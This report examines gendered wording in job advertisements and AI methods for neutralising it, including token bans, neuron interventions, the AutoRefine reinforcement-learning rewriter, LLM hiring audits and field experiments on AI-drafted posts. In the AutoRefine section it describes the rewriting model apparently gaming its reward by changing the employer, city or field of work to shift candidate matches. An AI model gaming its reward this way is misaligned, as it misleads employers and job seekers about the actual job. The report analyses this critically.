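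Claude models ignore the setting when a developer reaches them through software written for OpenAI, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* as it stood in September 2026. Some unsupported values, such as a request for several drafts at once, produce an error, but a list of banned tokens does not, so an employer who switched from an OpenAI model to Claude might not notice that the ban had stopped working.

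Backtracking doesn't avoid these limits, because Paech and colleagues' program needs the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the same Microsoft and Anthropic documents list that information as unsupported or ignored. Microsoft describes a way to make GPT-5 models follow a formal grammar, which could in theory exclude words, but Microsoft's example only fixes the layout of a question and an answer. Employers who use these models can still put the list in the prompt, generate several drafts and search them for the listed words. For more control than that, they need an open model that they or a supplier can run.

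### Switching off gender-related neurons

With an open model, researchers can also intervene before the model calculates any word probabilities. A neuron in a language model is a unit that outputs a number for each token the model processes. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looks for neurons that respond to one kind of gendered language, then switches some of them off. It uses Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, open models with seven or eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

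They ran masculine, feminine and neutral sentences through each model and recorded every neuron's output. For each neuron, they compared the average output, and how often the output was positive, across the three kinds of sentence. They assigned a neuron to a category if it scored highest on that kind of sentence and the differences were large enough, including a gap in average output of at least half a standard deviation. Most of the neurons they assigned in Qwen were in the first six of its 28 layers.

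The sentences came from two datasets. InclusiveGender has 25,800 sentences written by GPT-4o, each with a pronoun and a term such as "policewoman" or "police officer". GCGender has 4,176 sentences and is closer to the problem with job advertisements, because its gendered sentences contain adjectives from the Gaucher list and a longer list. Another model wrote the neutral versions.

In the test, each model rewrote a sentence as masculine, feminine or neutral, with and without the neurons for the other two categories. For the neutral rewrites, the table shows gendered and neutral terms as a percentage of all words, before and after switching off the masculine and feminine neurons.

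| Model and dataset | Masculine terms | Feminine terms | Neutral terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, InclusiveGender | 0.95 → 0.92 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 14.19 → 14.42 |
| Llama, InclusiveGender | 0.43 → 0.41 | 0.07 → 0.07 | 22.44 → 22.13 |
| Qwen, GCGender | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 6.43 → 6.42 |
| Llama, GCGender | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.06 → 0.06 | 10.12 → 10.13 |

These changes are tiny. You et al. acknowledge that no method they tried fully succeeded at neutral rewriting on GCGender. One reason is that the instruction to write neutrally had already removed almost all the masculine and feminine terms, leaving few for the intervention to remove.

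The method did better in a human evaluation that combined all three targets. Two annotators judged 200 rewrites with the intervention and 200 without. On average, the share that expressed the intended gender rose from 86% to 97% with the intervention, while the share that kept the original meaning fell from 96% to 93%. One annotator found that the intervention slightly improved how often the meaning was kept, while the other found a clear decline. In one example, the rewrite referred to a chairwoman who announced her decision to the board only as "the man".

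The study doesn't show whether the intervention affects gender-coded wording. Its term lists consist of words like "he", "salesman" and "they", so a rewrite could keep "competitive" or replace it with "supportive" and get the same result. The neutral list includes "leader", which is on the Gaucher list as a masculine word.

Candussio and colleagues also tried steering Gemma internally away from the concepts behind the forbidden words in the Taboo game. Only 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than when the prompt listed those words.

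The sentences in You and colleagues' datasets average 12 to 20 tokens, and the models could write at most 64 tokens in reply. A full advertisement has several hundred. Over that length, small losses of meaning in each sentence could add up until the advertisement describes a different job, but the study provides no evidence on whether this happens.

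## Can a model be trained on who is matched to an advertisement?

Matching systems are software that ranks candidates for a job or jobs for a candidate. A developer can train a model to rewrite job advertisements by rewarding it based on which candidates such a system matches to the new text. *Foundation Models at Work* appears to be the only published attempt to do this, and its gains were small and inconsistent. On data from a real hiring platform, the score that the training was meant to improve got worse.

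Suppose a matching system lists 50 candidates for the pricing engineer's job, 15 of them women, and the target is 25 women. A rewrite that raises the number of women to 20 gets a higher reward, whether it deletes "confident" or changes a phrase that is on no word list. Swapping "confident" for "driven" would not raise the reward unless it also changed the matches.

### Do matching systems react to wording?

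A model can learn about wording from the reward only if wording affects the ranking. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, from September 2026, tested this with 40 invented advertisements, half agentic and half communal. Six open models with three to eight billion parameters acted as recruiters and scored from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend each job to a candidate. The candidates' profiles were identical except for gender. In a second test, the models played the job seeker and scored their own interest.

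| Model's role | Gender | Agentic | Communal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | female | 6.72 | 7.53 | +0.82 |
| Recruiter | male | 6.85 | 7.11 | +0.26 |
| Job seeker | female | 8.35 | 8.47 | +0.12 |
| Job seeker | male | 8.46 | 8.22 | −0.23 |

Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. Its effect size, a rank-biserial correlation of 0.31, means that a randomly chosen communal score is higher than a randomly chosen agentic one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The correlation rose to 0.45 after the researchers adjusted for some models giving higher scores than others.

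The researchers describe this as a penalty for women in agentic advertisements, but the results could also mean that communal wording raised women's scores. In the table, men scored only 0.13 points higher than women with agentic wording, while women scored 0.42 points higher than men with communal wording. The study had no neutral advertisements, so it can't show which explanation is right. An employer who wanted these models to treat men and women alike would have done better with the agentic versions.

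The two sets also advertised different jobs, with titles such as "Regional Director" in one and "Patient Care Coordinator" in the other. When the researchers hid the titles, the difference for women was still 0.69 points, and when they showed only the titles, it was no longer significant. The description matters more than the title. But a description of patient care probably reveals the job, so hiding the titles doesn't fully separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the work.

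*Who Gets the Callback?* used the 332,044 real advertisements from the Indian government portal. For each one, six open models with seven to nine billion parameters chose which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X". The researchers then repeated the test with the names in reverse order. The table shows how often each model chose the woman.

| Model | Original order | Reverse order |
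|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 1.4% | 99.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 17.3% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.0% | 41.1% |
| Granite 3.1 | 61.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 87.3% | 99.2% |

Ministral's choices depended almost entirely on the order of the names, so a reward based on them would be useless. Llama 3.1 was far more stable, and the researchers used it to study the language of the advertisements. Individual words accounted for about half of the variation in Llama's probability of choosing the woman. "Empathy" and "honesty" raised this probability, while "aggression" and "vigilance" lowered it.

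Broader themes had small effects. A one-standard-deviation increase in words about communication was associated with a 1.2 percentage point rise in the probability of choosing the woman, and the same increase in words about power with a 0.6 point fall. These estimates don't hold the occupation constant, so the communication result may partly reflect jobs that involve a lot of communication. A requirement for career counselling skills had a larger effect, 7.6 points, but rewording the advertisement would hardly remove that requirement.

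Matching systems may also react to edits that have nothing to do with gender. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) found that models that retrieve candidates can be about as sensitive to non-demographic changes as to changes in gender or race. If matching systems behave this way, a rewriting model could earn a reward for an edit that changed the matches in the desired direction by chance.

### Showing neutral advertisements first

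A platform can also change the order in which job seekers see advertisements, without rewriting them. Kumar, Masoudian and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Job Ranking Systems Using Job Advertisement Neutrality*, with 2,085 British advertisements for 14 occupations. Reliable collections of CVs are hard to find, so they instead used 200 online biographies for each occupation and renamed every man Bob and every woman Alice.

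They didn't start from a word list. They made a copy of each biography with the gender swapped, and used a technique called integrated gradients to estimate how much each word in an advertisement contributed to the ranking scores of the original and the copy. From this they calculated a "biasedness" for each word and kept the 20 most biased words for each occupation. An advertisement's neutrality is one minus the average biasedness of the listed words it contains, counting repeated words each time:

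neutrality = 1 − (sum of biasedness × occurrences) ÷ (total occurrences)

Suppose an advertisement uses a word with a biasedness of 0.4 three times and one with a biasedness of 0.1 once. Its neutrality score is 1 − (1.2 + 0.1)/4, or 0.675. Using the less biased word four more times raises the score to 0.79, although it doubles the number of listed words. An advertisement with one listed word or none gets the maximum score of 1.

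A ranking model chose the ten most relevant advertisements for each candidate, and the program then sorted them by neutrality. Kumar and colleagues measured ranking quality with NDCG, a score that approaches 1 as relevant results move to the top. With the BERT language model, NDCG rose from 0.812 to 0.870, and the gap in ranking quality between men and women fell from 0.117 to 0.065. A second model, DistilRoBERTa, gave similar results.

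Sorting made the ranking more relevant, which is odd because the neutrality score uses no information about the candidate. Kumar and colleagues don't explain this. Sorting also left the average neutrality unchanged, since each candidate still got the same ten advertisements. Training BERT to favour neutral advertisements instead raised the average neutrality of the top ten from 0.738 to 0.821, but the gap between men and women grew slightly, to 0.124. The gap shrank when candidates got the same advertisements in a new order but not when they got more neutral ones, so it is doubtful that neutral wording caused the reduction.

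### How AutoRefine rewrites an advertisement

AutoRefine, the method in *Foundation Models at Work*, changes the text itself. It has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on job descriptions, without any regard for fairness.
2. They built a simulated matching system. It uses BERT to turn each description and each candidate's profile into an embedding, selects the 50 profiles most similar to the description, and compares their genders and locations with target shares.
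3. A second model learned to estimate V, the future reward to expect from each possible next token.
4. During writing, the program multiplies GPT-2's probability for each token by exp(βV) and rescales the results.

The number β controls how strongly the second model can change GPT-2's choices. In the invented draft that has reached "We want a", GPT-2 assigns a probability of 0.30 to "confident" and 0.25 to "skilled". If V is 0.03 higher for "skilled", setting β to 8 raises the ratio of "skilled" to "confident" from 0.83 to 0.83 × exp(0.24), or 1.06, so "skilled" becomes slightly more likely. With β at 64, "skilled" is almost six times as likely as "confident". The effect depends on the rest of the draft, because V does, whereas a token ban would block "confident" everywhere.

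The second model uses offline reinforcement learning, so it learns from existing texts with known rewards. The researchers chose this because matching every new draft against up to a million candidates would be slow. The model was meant to learn which wording attracts a balanced set of candidates for a given job. But because it learns mostly from advertisements for different jobs, it could easily learn which jobs attract a balanced set instead.

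An online method, in which the model learns from its own attempts, would avoid this if it compared several versions of the same advertisement. AlphaGalileo's *Exploiting large language model with reinforcement learning for generative job recommendations* (2026) describes a job recommendation system, GIRL, that uses PPO, a common online method. Its reward comes from a model that scores how well a CV matches a job description. GIRL has no gender target, but a developer could add one.

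### Measuring the distance from a target

AutoRefine uses the 1-Wasserstein distance to compare the matched candidates with the target. This is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, where effort means the share moved multiplied by how far it moves. With two groups placed one unit apart, it is simply the difference between the actual and target shares:

distance = |actual share of women − target share of women|

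If 30% of the matched candidates are women and the target is 50%, the distance is 0.2. In a list of 50, ten places would have to go from men to women to reach the target, and 10/50 is 0.2. The distance is 0 when the shares are equal and 1 when one group is all men and the other all women.

The calculation is less natural with more groups, because the result depends on how far apart the groups are. AutoRefine also applies the distance to candidates' locations, but there is no obvious way to say how far "Europe" is from "remote" on a scale from 0 to 1.

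The paper prints the reward as the gender distance plus the location distance. Taken literally, this would train the model to get as far from the target as possible. A minus sign is probably missing, since the published scores are negative and the researchers treat scores closer to zero as better. An appendix gives a second version that also rewards good language:

reward = language quality − λ × (gender distance − location distance)

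Here λ sets the weight of the diversity terms. This version correctly subtracts the gender distance, but the minus sign inside the brackets makes it add the location distance, so it would reward a worse mix of locations. The formulas also don't explain the size of the published scores, which are typically around −20. Two distances of at most 1 can't add up to more than 2, so the program must have scaled them in a way that the formulas omit.

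### Results on three sets of candidates

In the first test, the researchers used posts from Hacker News, a technology forum where employers advertise jobs and job seekers introduce themselves. In the second, they matched Hacker News advertisements with 50,000 online biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. In the third, they used 5,745 vacancies and a million candidate profiles from Workable, a hiring platform where two of them work. The table shows the results before and after rewriting.

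| Measure | Hacker News | Bias in Bios | Workable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity score (closer to 0 is better) | −23.48 → −20.17 | −6.14 → −5.93 | −20.96 → −22.67 |
| Impact ratio, women | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.70 → 0.55 | 0.62 → 0.67 |
| Impact ratio, men | 0.76 → 0.78 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.63 → 0.59 |

The impact ratio comes from New York City's rules for auditing hiring software. In this study, it compares how often men and women in the top 50 also reach the top ten. If the top 50 has 30 men and 20 women, and the top ten has seven men and three women, the rates are 23.3% for men and 15% for women. The women's impact ratio is 15/23.3, or 0.64, and the men's is 1. Both averages in the table can be below 1 because men have the higher rate for some advertisements and women for others.

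A list can have a perfect impact ratio and still be unbalanced. If the top 50 has 45 men and five women, and the top ten has nine men and one woman, then 20% of each group reaches the top ten and both impact ratios are 1.

The paper's main result, a 14% improvement on Hacker News, provides very little evidence about gender because the profiles didn't state a gender and the researchers assigned one at random. No wording could systematically attract women from this pool, since the profiles labelled female didn't differ systematically from those labelled male. Even an ideal advertisement would miss the 50% target by about 5.6 percentage points on average, because the top 50 is a small random sample. Any real improvement probably came from the candidates' locations, which were genuine.

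GPT-2 without any fairness training also improved the score, to −21.75, about half of AutoRefine's gain. The researchers tried seven values of β between 2 and 128, and the published result comes from the best of them. At five of the seven values, AutoRefine scored worse than GPT-2 alone. Scores showed no clear trend as β increased, although a stronger push towards the reward should have had a larger effect if the second model had learned something useful.

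The biographies provide a better test because their subjects' genders are not random. The diversity score improved by about 3%, but the women's impact ratio fell from 0.70 to 0.55. The researchers emphasize a different measure, the true-positive gap, which covers only candidates whose occupation fits the advertisement. It is the share of these women who reach the top of the list minus the share of these men who do.

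| Occupation | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| Attorney | 0.009 | −0.007 |
| Accountant | −0.006 | 0.023 |
| Professor | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Journalist | −0.038 | −0.012 |

The gap shrank for every occupation except accountant. But the original gap favoured women in three of the five occupations, including software engineer, where the change removed most of a small advantage for women. That may be fairer by this measure, but it would not help an employer who wanted more women to see the vacancy.

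On Workable's data, the women's impact ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.67, with a p-value of 0.069. The researchers tested ten measures, and ten independent measures would produce at least one p-value that low about half the time by chance. The diversity score, which AutoRefine was meant to improve, got 8% worse. This is the test closest to real use, and it gives little reason to think the method works.

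### Changing the wording or changing the job

Employers would want some of AutoRefine's edits. In one advertisement, it replaced "maniacally focused on" with "dedicated to". A word list might have missed the original phrase, but a model trained with a reward based on who is matched to the advertisement could in principle learn to make this kind of edit.

Other edits changed the job itself. A rewrite that replaced "NVIDIA" with "MIT" raised the diversity score from −25.35 to −13.35, and one that moved a company from Princeton to Paris raised it from −20.35 to −9.85. In an advertisement for a laboratory start-up, "cells and molecules" became "databases and documents". The researchers treat these changes as factual errors, but the model may also have learned to make them because they raise its reward. A different employer, city or field of work attracts different candidates, and the diversity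 score doesn't penalize advertising a job that doesn't exist.

The automatic ratings of text quality didn't reveal this problem. AutoRefine's advertisements got the same average ratings as the originals for naturalness, coherence, groundedness and understandability, while GPT-2 alone scored lower on all four. Groundedness is supposed to measure whether a text sticks to its source, and AutoRefine got the maximum of 1.0. The researchers also added language quality to the reward, but this lengthened training from ten hours to three days and didn't significantly improve the diversity score or the impact ratios.

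A developer could limit this kind of cheating by fixing the employer, location, duties and qualifications, and letting the model change only the sentences around them. These edits would probably have a smaller effect on the matches, but it would come from the wording.

### Who decides the target?

If a model is rewarded for who its advertisements are matched to, nobody has to choose neutral words, but someone still has to decide what share of women is right. For the Hacker News data, the target was the equal split that the researchers had created. For Workable, they used the shares in the whole pool of candidates: 43.6% male, 34.2% female and 22.2% unknown. These figures came from software that predicted each candidate's gender.

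If most qualified nurses in the pool are women and most qualified electricians are men, applying the same target to every vacancy means the model has to attract fewer women to the nursing job and fewer men to the electrician's job. The Workable test also treated all million candidates as viable for every vacancy, so the system could get closer to the target by matching people who couldn't do the work. Because "unknown" is one of the groups, an advertisement could also improve its score by attracting more people whose gender the software failed to predict.

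A target based on qualified candidates would avoid some of these problems. If 20% of the qualified engineers are women, an advertisement whose matches are 20% women would count as neutral. However, an employer who wants to change the make-up of the occupation may prefer 30% or 50%, and a reward can't establish which target is right. The target should at least be public, since it determines which changes count as improvements during training.

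### Why a match is not an application

The researchers say that their matching system simulates both software recommendations and people's decisions to apply. It could be a reasonable model of the recommendations, but they give no evidence that it models the decisions. The system compares the embeddings of a profile and an advertisement, and no candidate reads the advertisement. A woman might rank higher after a rewrite because the new version mentions a skill in her profile, even if she finds it less appealing.

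The system was also poor at finding suitable people. For software engineering advertisements, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.086, on a scale where 1 means that the first candidate on the list always has the right occupation. A software engineer was therefore at the top of the list for at most 8.6% of these advertisements. After rewriting, the mean reciprocal rank fell to 0.066, which the researchers call a slight decrease. When so many of the leading candidates have the wrong occupation, the share of women among them is weak evidence of who would apply.

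The Indian audit allows a rough comparison with real applicants. For 1,594 words, it compared how strongly each word pushed Llama 3.1 towards choosing the woman with how strongly the word was associated with a higher share of female applicants on another Indian job site. The correlation was 0.158, a weak positive relationship that accounts for only about 2.5% of the variation between words. A rewriter trained on Llama 3.1's choices would therefore mostly learn which words affect those choices, rather than which words affect who applies.

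Asking a model to play a job seeker doesn't solve this problem. In *Linguistic Triggers*, models playing women responded almost identically to agentic and communal advertisements, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as predictions of human behaviour. The instructions given to a model can also matter more than the advertisement. In the Indian audit, Llama 3.1 chose the woman 95.4% of the time when told to act as a person with high openness to experience, but 11% of the time when told to be disagreeable.

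Matches themselves matter on a platform that uses them to decide who sees a vacancy, because people rarely apply for jobs they never see. Such a platform could train a rewriter on its own ranking system and then check whether more women saw the advertisement. An increase would be a real effect on exposure, but it would depend on that ranking system, and an update could remove it even if the advertisement stayed the same.

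## What do neutral rewrites cost in fluency, information and employer intent?

Neutral rewriting probably does little harm to fluency now that models write grammatical English. Lost information is harder to spot, because an advertisement usually reads just as well with a duty missing. A rewrite can also go against what the employer wanted, and nobody can detect that by measuring the text.

### What fluency scores measure

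Perplexity is a common automatic measure of fluency, based on how predictable a text is to a language model. The model calculates the probability of each word given the words before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If every word has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Garbled sentences have a high perplexity because they contain improbable words. But stock phrases are predictable, so replacing a specific requirement with "good communication skills" can improve the score.

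Other measures, such as the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, compare the rewrite with the original. This coefficient is twice the number of words the two texts share, divided by the total number of words in both, so identical texts score 1. Changing "lead our pricing team" to "work with our pricing team" in the invented advertisement gives a coefficient of 44/47, or 0.94, because the original has 23 words, the new version has 24 and they share 22. Perplexity would hardly change, because both phrases are ordinary English. But the engineer would no longer lead the team, and might not even belong to it.

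Automatic checks against the source can fail too, as they did when AutoRefine changed an employer and a city. Another AutoRefine rewrite from *Foundation Models at Work* changed "donor" to "investor". An advertisement with that change would still read well but could attract people who know about finance to a charity fundraising job.

GPT-3 wrote convincing advertisements for the wrong job, which suggests that human judges can miss such errors too. A researcher has to show judges the original and ask whether the job is still the same, as well as whether the text sounds natural.

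In *It's How You Ask* (2026), researchers rewrote people's chatbot requests in styles associated with women or with men, then had annotators rate how realistic the rewrites were and whether they still asked for the same thing. Realism averaged 4.33 for the male-associated style and 3.35 for the female-associated style. On task preservation, where the researchers counted 3 to 5 as broadly successful, requests about job applications averaged 3.12 and requests about resignation letters 2.70. Realism and task preservation are different questions, so even rewrites that sound natural need their content checked.

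The annotators often disagreed about whether the task was the same. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They were judging chatbot requests, not job advertisements, but one person's overall impression is probably an unreliable check for advertisements too. People agree more easily on narrow questions, such as whether both versions describe a management job.

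Job seekers appear to care about both fluency and detail. The résumé company Resume Genius commissioned a survey of 1,000 active job seekers in the United States in March 2026. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Fake job listings are fueling new anxiety for today’s job seekers*, 52% named poor grammar and typos as signs of a fake advertisement, and the same share named vague information about the company. The survey didn't measure whether these signs stop people from applying, but an editor who fixes the grammar by making the text vaguer may gain nothing.

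### Does the word state a task, a requirement or a tone?

Changing "lead" to "manage" keeps the duty of leading and lowers the advertisement's masculine density from 17.4% to 13.0%. Changing it to "work with" is a worse edit because it loses that duty, yet it lowers the density slightly further, to 12.5%, only because the phrase is one word longer.

Before changing a listed word, an editor can ask whether it states a task, a requirement or only a tone. A task is something the person hired will do, and a requirement is something the employer would reject a candidate for lacking. If the employer can't name a duty or selection decision that depends on the word, it only sets a tone. The table applies this test to the invented advertisement, with answers an employer might give.

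| Original wording | What the employer explains | Kind | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lead our pricing team" | The engineer assigns the team's work and reviews its performance. | task | "manage our pricing team" |
| "analytical" | Candidates must be able to estimate how demand changes with price. | requirement | "able to estimate how demand changes with price" |
| "confident" | It sounded good. | tone | delete |

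The employer has to supply the detail for "analytical", but that detail helps candidates judge whether they qualify, since far more people would call themselves analytical than could do this calculation.

The answers can also change the edit. Some lead engineers make the technical decisions but don't manage anyone, and for them "manage" would be as wrong as "work with". If "confident" turns out to mean that the engineer has to defend price changes to the board, the employer should say so, because deleting the word would hide part of the job.

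Rewrites should keep facts about pay, hours and pressure, just as they should keep tasks. An employer can cut "fast-paced" if it only adds energy. If it means the engineer has to update prices every hour during sales, the advertisement should include that fact. Some readers may find the job less appealing as a result, but they are better off knowing before they apply.

### What happened when AI wrote the first draft

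The best evidence on lost information comes from a field experiment on AI drafting, which shows what employers do with a fluent draft. The same habits could affect how they treat a neutral rewrite, although the experiment did not test neutral wording and the model's prompt didn't mention gender.

In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) studied an online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work, from short projects to full-time jobs. The experiment covered 181,962 employers who were about to post their first job there between 7 June and 20 July 2023, according to an earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (2024). The platform offered AI writing help to about half of them, chosen at random. Employers who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote a full post that they could edit. The other half wrote their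 posts as usual.

MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts* reports that employers offered AI help were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. However, the number of hires did not rise, and each post was 15% less likely to lead to a hire.

The extra posts could account for all of the fall in hires per post. Suppose 100 posts lead to 20 hires without AI, and with AI there are 119 posts. If none of the 19 extra posts leads to a hire and the others do as well as before, the rate drops from 20% to 16.8%. That is a fall of 16%, almost exactly the fall observed. Wiles and Horton also found that the extra jobs came from employers who were less intent on hiring. Generic wording may have contributed, and MIT Sloan's account attributes part of the fall to it, but we can't tell from the totals how much.

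There is more direct evidence that the posts themselves became more generic. In MIT Sloan's example, an employer needs a programmer with at least four years of experience and knowledge of Python and Julia, but the AI might write a post for an experienced go-getter with a background in software engineering.

The 2024 draft measured how alike the posts became by comparing the embedding of each post with those of all the others. The average similarity rose from 0.753 to 0.767. The posts' averages ranged only from about 0.67 to 0.81, so the increase is roughly a tenth of that range. Posts also became more alike in length. The median rose from 56 words to 88 while the mean hardly changed, because short posts got longer and very long ones got shorter.

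One exchange from the experiment shows how a draft can get longer without becoming more informative. An employer asked for an Excel database of how often a search term appeared in certain business media. The AI repeated the request and added five skills: strong Excel knowledge, working with large data sets, research, attention to detail and time management. Candidates could have guessed most of these, and they still didn't know how many publications the job involved or when it was due. The draft contains no words from the Gaucher list, so a word-list check would not flag it.

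Some of this vagueness arose because the prompt asked for a description of around 100 words and the model had only a sentence or two to base it on. It couldn't mention Python if the employer hadn't. A neutral rewrite normally starts from a finished advertisement, which already contains the details, and the risk is that the model might remove them. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much information a neutral rewrite would lose.

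An increase in applications doesn't show that a post kept its information. In Wiles and Horton's 2024 draft, posts without AI received an average of 16 applications, and posts in the AI group received about one more. Applicants had been treating a long, detailed post as a sign that the employer was serious, but that sign became unreliable once long posts took almost no effort to write. Wiles and Horton estimate that the time job seekers wasted made the loss per post six times as large as the employers' time savings.

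### Employers who want different things

If the engineer will run the team, an employer who mainly wants the pricing advertisement to be accurate should accept "manage" in place of "lead" but refuse "work with", regardless of the effect on the score. A figure such as "raise the profit margin by two points in a year" would also be more useful than "challenging goals".

An employer who wants more women to apply has a different aim, which a neutral text may or may not achieve. Researchers writing for the Rotman School of Management argue that masculine wording suggests a field full of men, which can make women doubt that they would belong there. If they are right, this employer has a good reason to delete masculine wording such as "confident", though the researchers acknowledge that complete neutrality may be impossible.

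The same employer has no reason to hide the management duty. A woman looking for her first management job might skip an advertisement for a role where she would only "work with" a team, so this edit could lose some of the applicants the employer wants most. A better word-list score would not reveal the mistake. Telling the model to attract women is also risky, because the model may add communal stereotypes.

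A third employer may want the advertisement to sound competitive. If the company ranks its staff and pays bonuses by rank, candidates should know, and "Your bonus depends on how your results rank within the team" is clearer than "We want a competitive engineer". (The Gaucher list counts "depends" as feminine, so an advertisement could describe competition between colleagues and still get a more feminine score.) If there is no ranking and the employer just likes energetic language, "competitive" is a matter of tone. A model can reasonably suggest a plainer version, but the employer may still prefer the original.

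These employers could all type the same request for "a neutral version", but the right edits differ for each, and the request doesn't contain enough information to determine which edits are right.

### Neutral by default, or ask first?

The case for making neutral wording the default is that most employers publish the draft they are given. In the experiment with AI drafts, about 75% of employers offered the tool used it, and most of those made no edits, according to MIT Sloan. If a model's ordinary drafts lean masculine, as Yanni's GPT-4 postings did, employers will publish that wording without having chosen it. A neutral default would change many advertisements with almost no effort from employers.

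The wording could matter because the advertisement is usually a candidate's first contact with the employer. Hu, Denier and colleagues argue in *Language in job advertisements* that advertisements "gatekeep" the workforce by signalling what sort of person the employer has in mind. *Gendered language in job announcements*, a guide from the International Labour Organization's training centre (ITCILO), presents neutral wording as a nudge, a small change that steers people without taking away their choices.

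The best objection to neutral rewriting by default is that an employer who doesn't edit an AI draft will also miss its mistakes, such as "lead" becoming "work with". The benefit may be small too. Castilla and Rho, who studied American job seekers, concluded that the wording of advertisements has "no effects that matter in practice" on how women and men apply, according to the recruitment publication ERE. If they are right, a default that sometimes removes a duty does harm for very little benefit.

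One reason to ask the employer first is that they know things the model doesn't, such as whether the engineer will manage anyone. Overruling an employer is also harder to justify for a word like "competitive" than for a request for male applicants. *Context-Aware Discrimination Detection in Job Vacancies using Computational Language Models* (2022) points out that explicit discrimination is illegal in most if not all cases, whereas people can disagree about whether biased wording is discriminatory at all. Word associations also vary between cultures. ITCILO advises checking whether a word list suits the local culture, and a local employer may be able to judge this well.

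But questions only help if people think about the answers. Employers use these tools to save time, and someone asked 12 questions about adjectives will probably click "keep" or "accept" each time without much thought. *Early insights into the labor market effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 essay by Wiles and Horton, describes research in which recruiters with a very good AI system followed its recommendations even when they were wrong, and recruiters with a worse system performed better. A model that is usually right about neutral wording could make employers careless in the same way, so they would pay less attention to the few harmful edits.

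The right rule seems to depend on the kind of word. Neutral wording is a sensible default for words that only set a tone, because a mistake there does little harm and the employer can undo it. It is also sensible for job titles and pronouns, because the neutral form usually describes the same job and European law requires neutral titles. For tasks and requirements, the original wording should stay until the employer approves a change. Employers then have only a few questions to answer, and these are about the job, which they know better than the connotations of adjectives.

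### A workflow that shows the edits

A tool could apply this rule as follows:

1. The employer fills in a short form with the main duties, who manages whom, essential qualifications, pay, hours and location. The form also asks whether the aim is accuracy, more applications from women or a particular tone.
2. The model marks each word it wants to change as a task, a requirement or a tone, and shows the old and new wording side by side.
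3. Tone edits take effect immediately, with a button to undo each one.
4. Edits to tasks and requirements wait for an answer to a specific question, such as "Will this person manage the pricing team?" Neither answer is selected in advance.
5. The tool lists the duties and requirements that a candidate would find in the new text, next to those on the form. The employer confirms the list before publishing.

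The last step is useful because people find a gap in a short list more easily than in a well-written paragraph. For example, they can easily see that the form has "manages the pricing team" while the new text only supports "works with the pricing team". The model shouldn't see the form when it extracts the second list, because it might copy the missing duty from the form.

A general reminder to edit is unlikely to be enough. The platform in Wiles and Horton's experiment told employers to "take time to review your job post and make it your own", but posts from employers who used the AI still had an average Sørensen–Dice coefficient of 0.89 with the AI's draft. These employers may still have checked the content, since changing a single word can correct a serious mistake. But they used the "Add more details" button on only 2% of posts.

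There is some evidence that AI suggestions work better when people keep their own text. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025), in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires*, ran an experiment with nearly half a million job seekers and found that writing assistance raised the probability of getting hired by 8%. In her doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Labor Market Matching*, Wiles stresses that AI improved these résumés but did not write them entirely. The comparison with job posts is loose because a job seeker has a strong reason to keep a résumé accurate, and many of the employers were hardly trying to hire.

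There is little evidence on whether employers accept neutral edits, since Ongig's figures leave out rejected suggestions. *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments* describes an experiment by Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) in which employers on a Spanish-language job platform withdrew two of 1,242 advertisements from gender-neutral editing. This suggests that few employers object strongly to neutral grammar, though some may not have noticed the edits. It doesn't show that they would accept changes to an advertisement's tone or the duties it lists.

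No published study appears to have measured how often employers undo a gender-neutral edit that leaves out part of the job. A company with a rewriting tool could measure this by inserting a few deliberate errors, such as "work with" for "lead", and counting how many employers correct them before the advertisement goes live. It would then have to restore the right wording wherever an employer missed the error. If most employers approved the errors, the confirmation step would not be working, and it would be safer to stop the model from editing duties.

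## Do applicants respond to less gendered wording in English advertisements?

Less masculine wording may draw slightly more women to some jobs, but the average effect seems close to zero. In laboratory experiments, women found jobs somewhat less appealing when the advertisements contained many masculine words. A Canadian investment firm received a slightly higher share of applications from women after it removed such words from one job advertisement. But among nearly half a million job seekers on a recruitment platform, the wording of an advertisement was almost unrelated to whether women or men enquired about the job.

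### The steps between a word and an application

Psychologists who expect wording to matter think it affects applicants in several steps. A woman reads that a company wants someone "dominant" and "competitive" and infers that mostly men work there. She then expects not to belong, finds the job less appealing and doesn't apply. Researchers can test the first steps with a questionnaire, but they need a real vacancy to test whether people apply. The effect is likely to shrink with each step because other things matter too. For example, someone may find a job less appealing and still apply because the pay is good.

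Wording also can't affect people who never open the advertisement. WorkLife's *How AI can rewrite job descriptions to be more gender inclusive* (2023) gives early figures for male-dominated occupations from the University of Pittsburgh and Phenom, a recruitment software company. Only 16% of the vacancies' viewers were women. Among viewers, 52% of the men and 19% of the women applied, so women made up about 6.5% of applicants.

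If new wording doubled women's application rate, their share of applicants would rise to about 12%. Even if it closed the gap between women's and men's application rates, women's share would reach only 16%. Wording may explain little of that gap, since pay, hours and the work itself also affect who applies.

### Experiments with masculine and feminine versions

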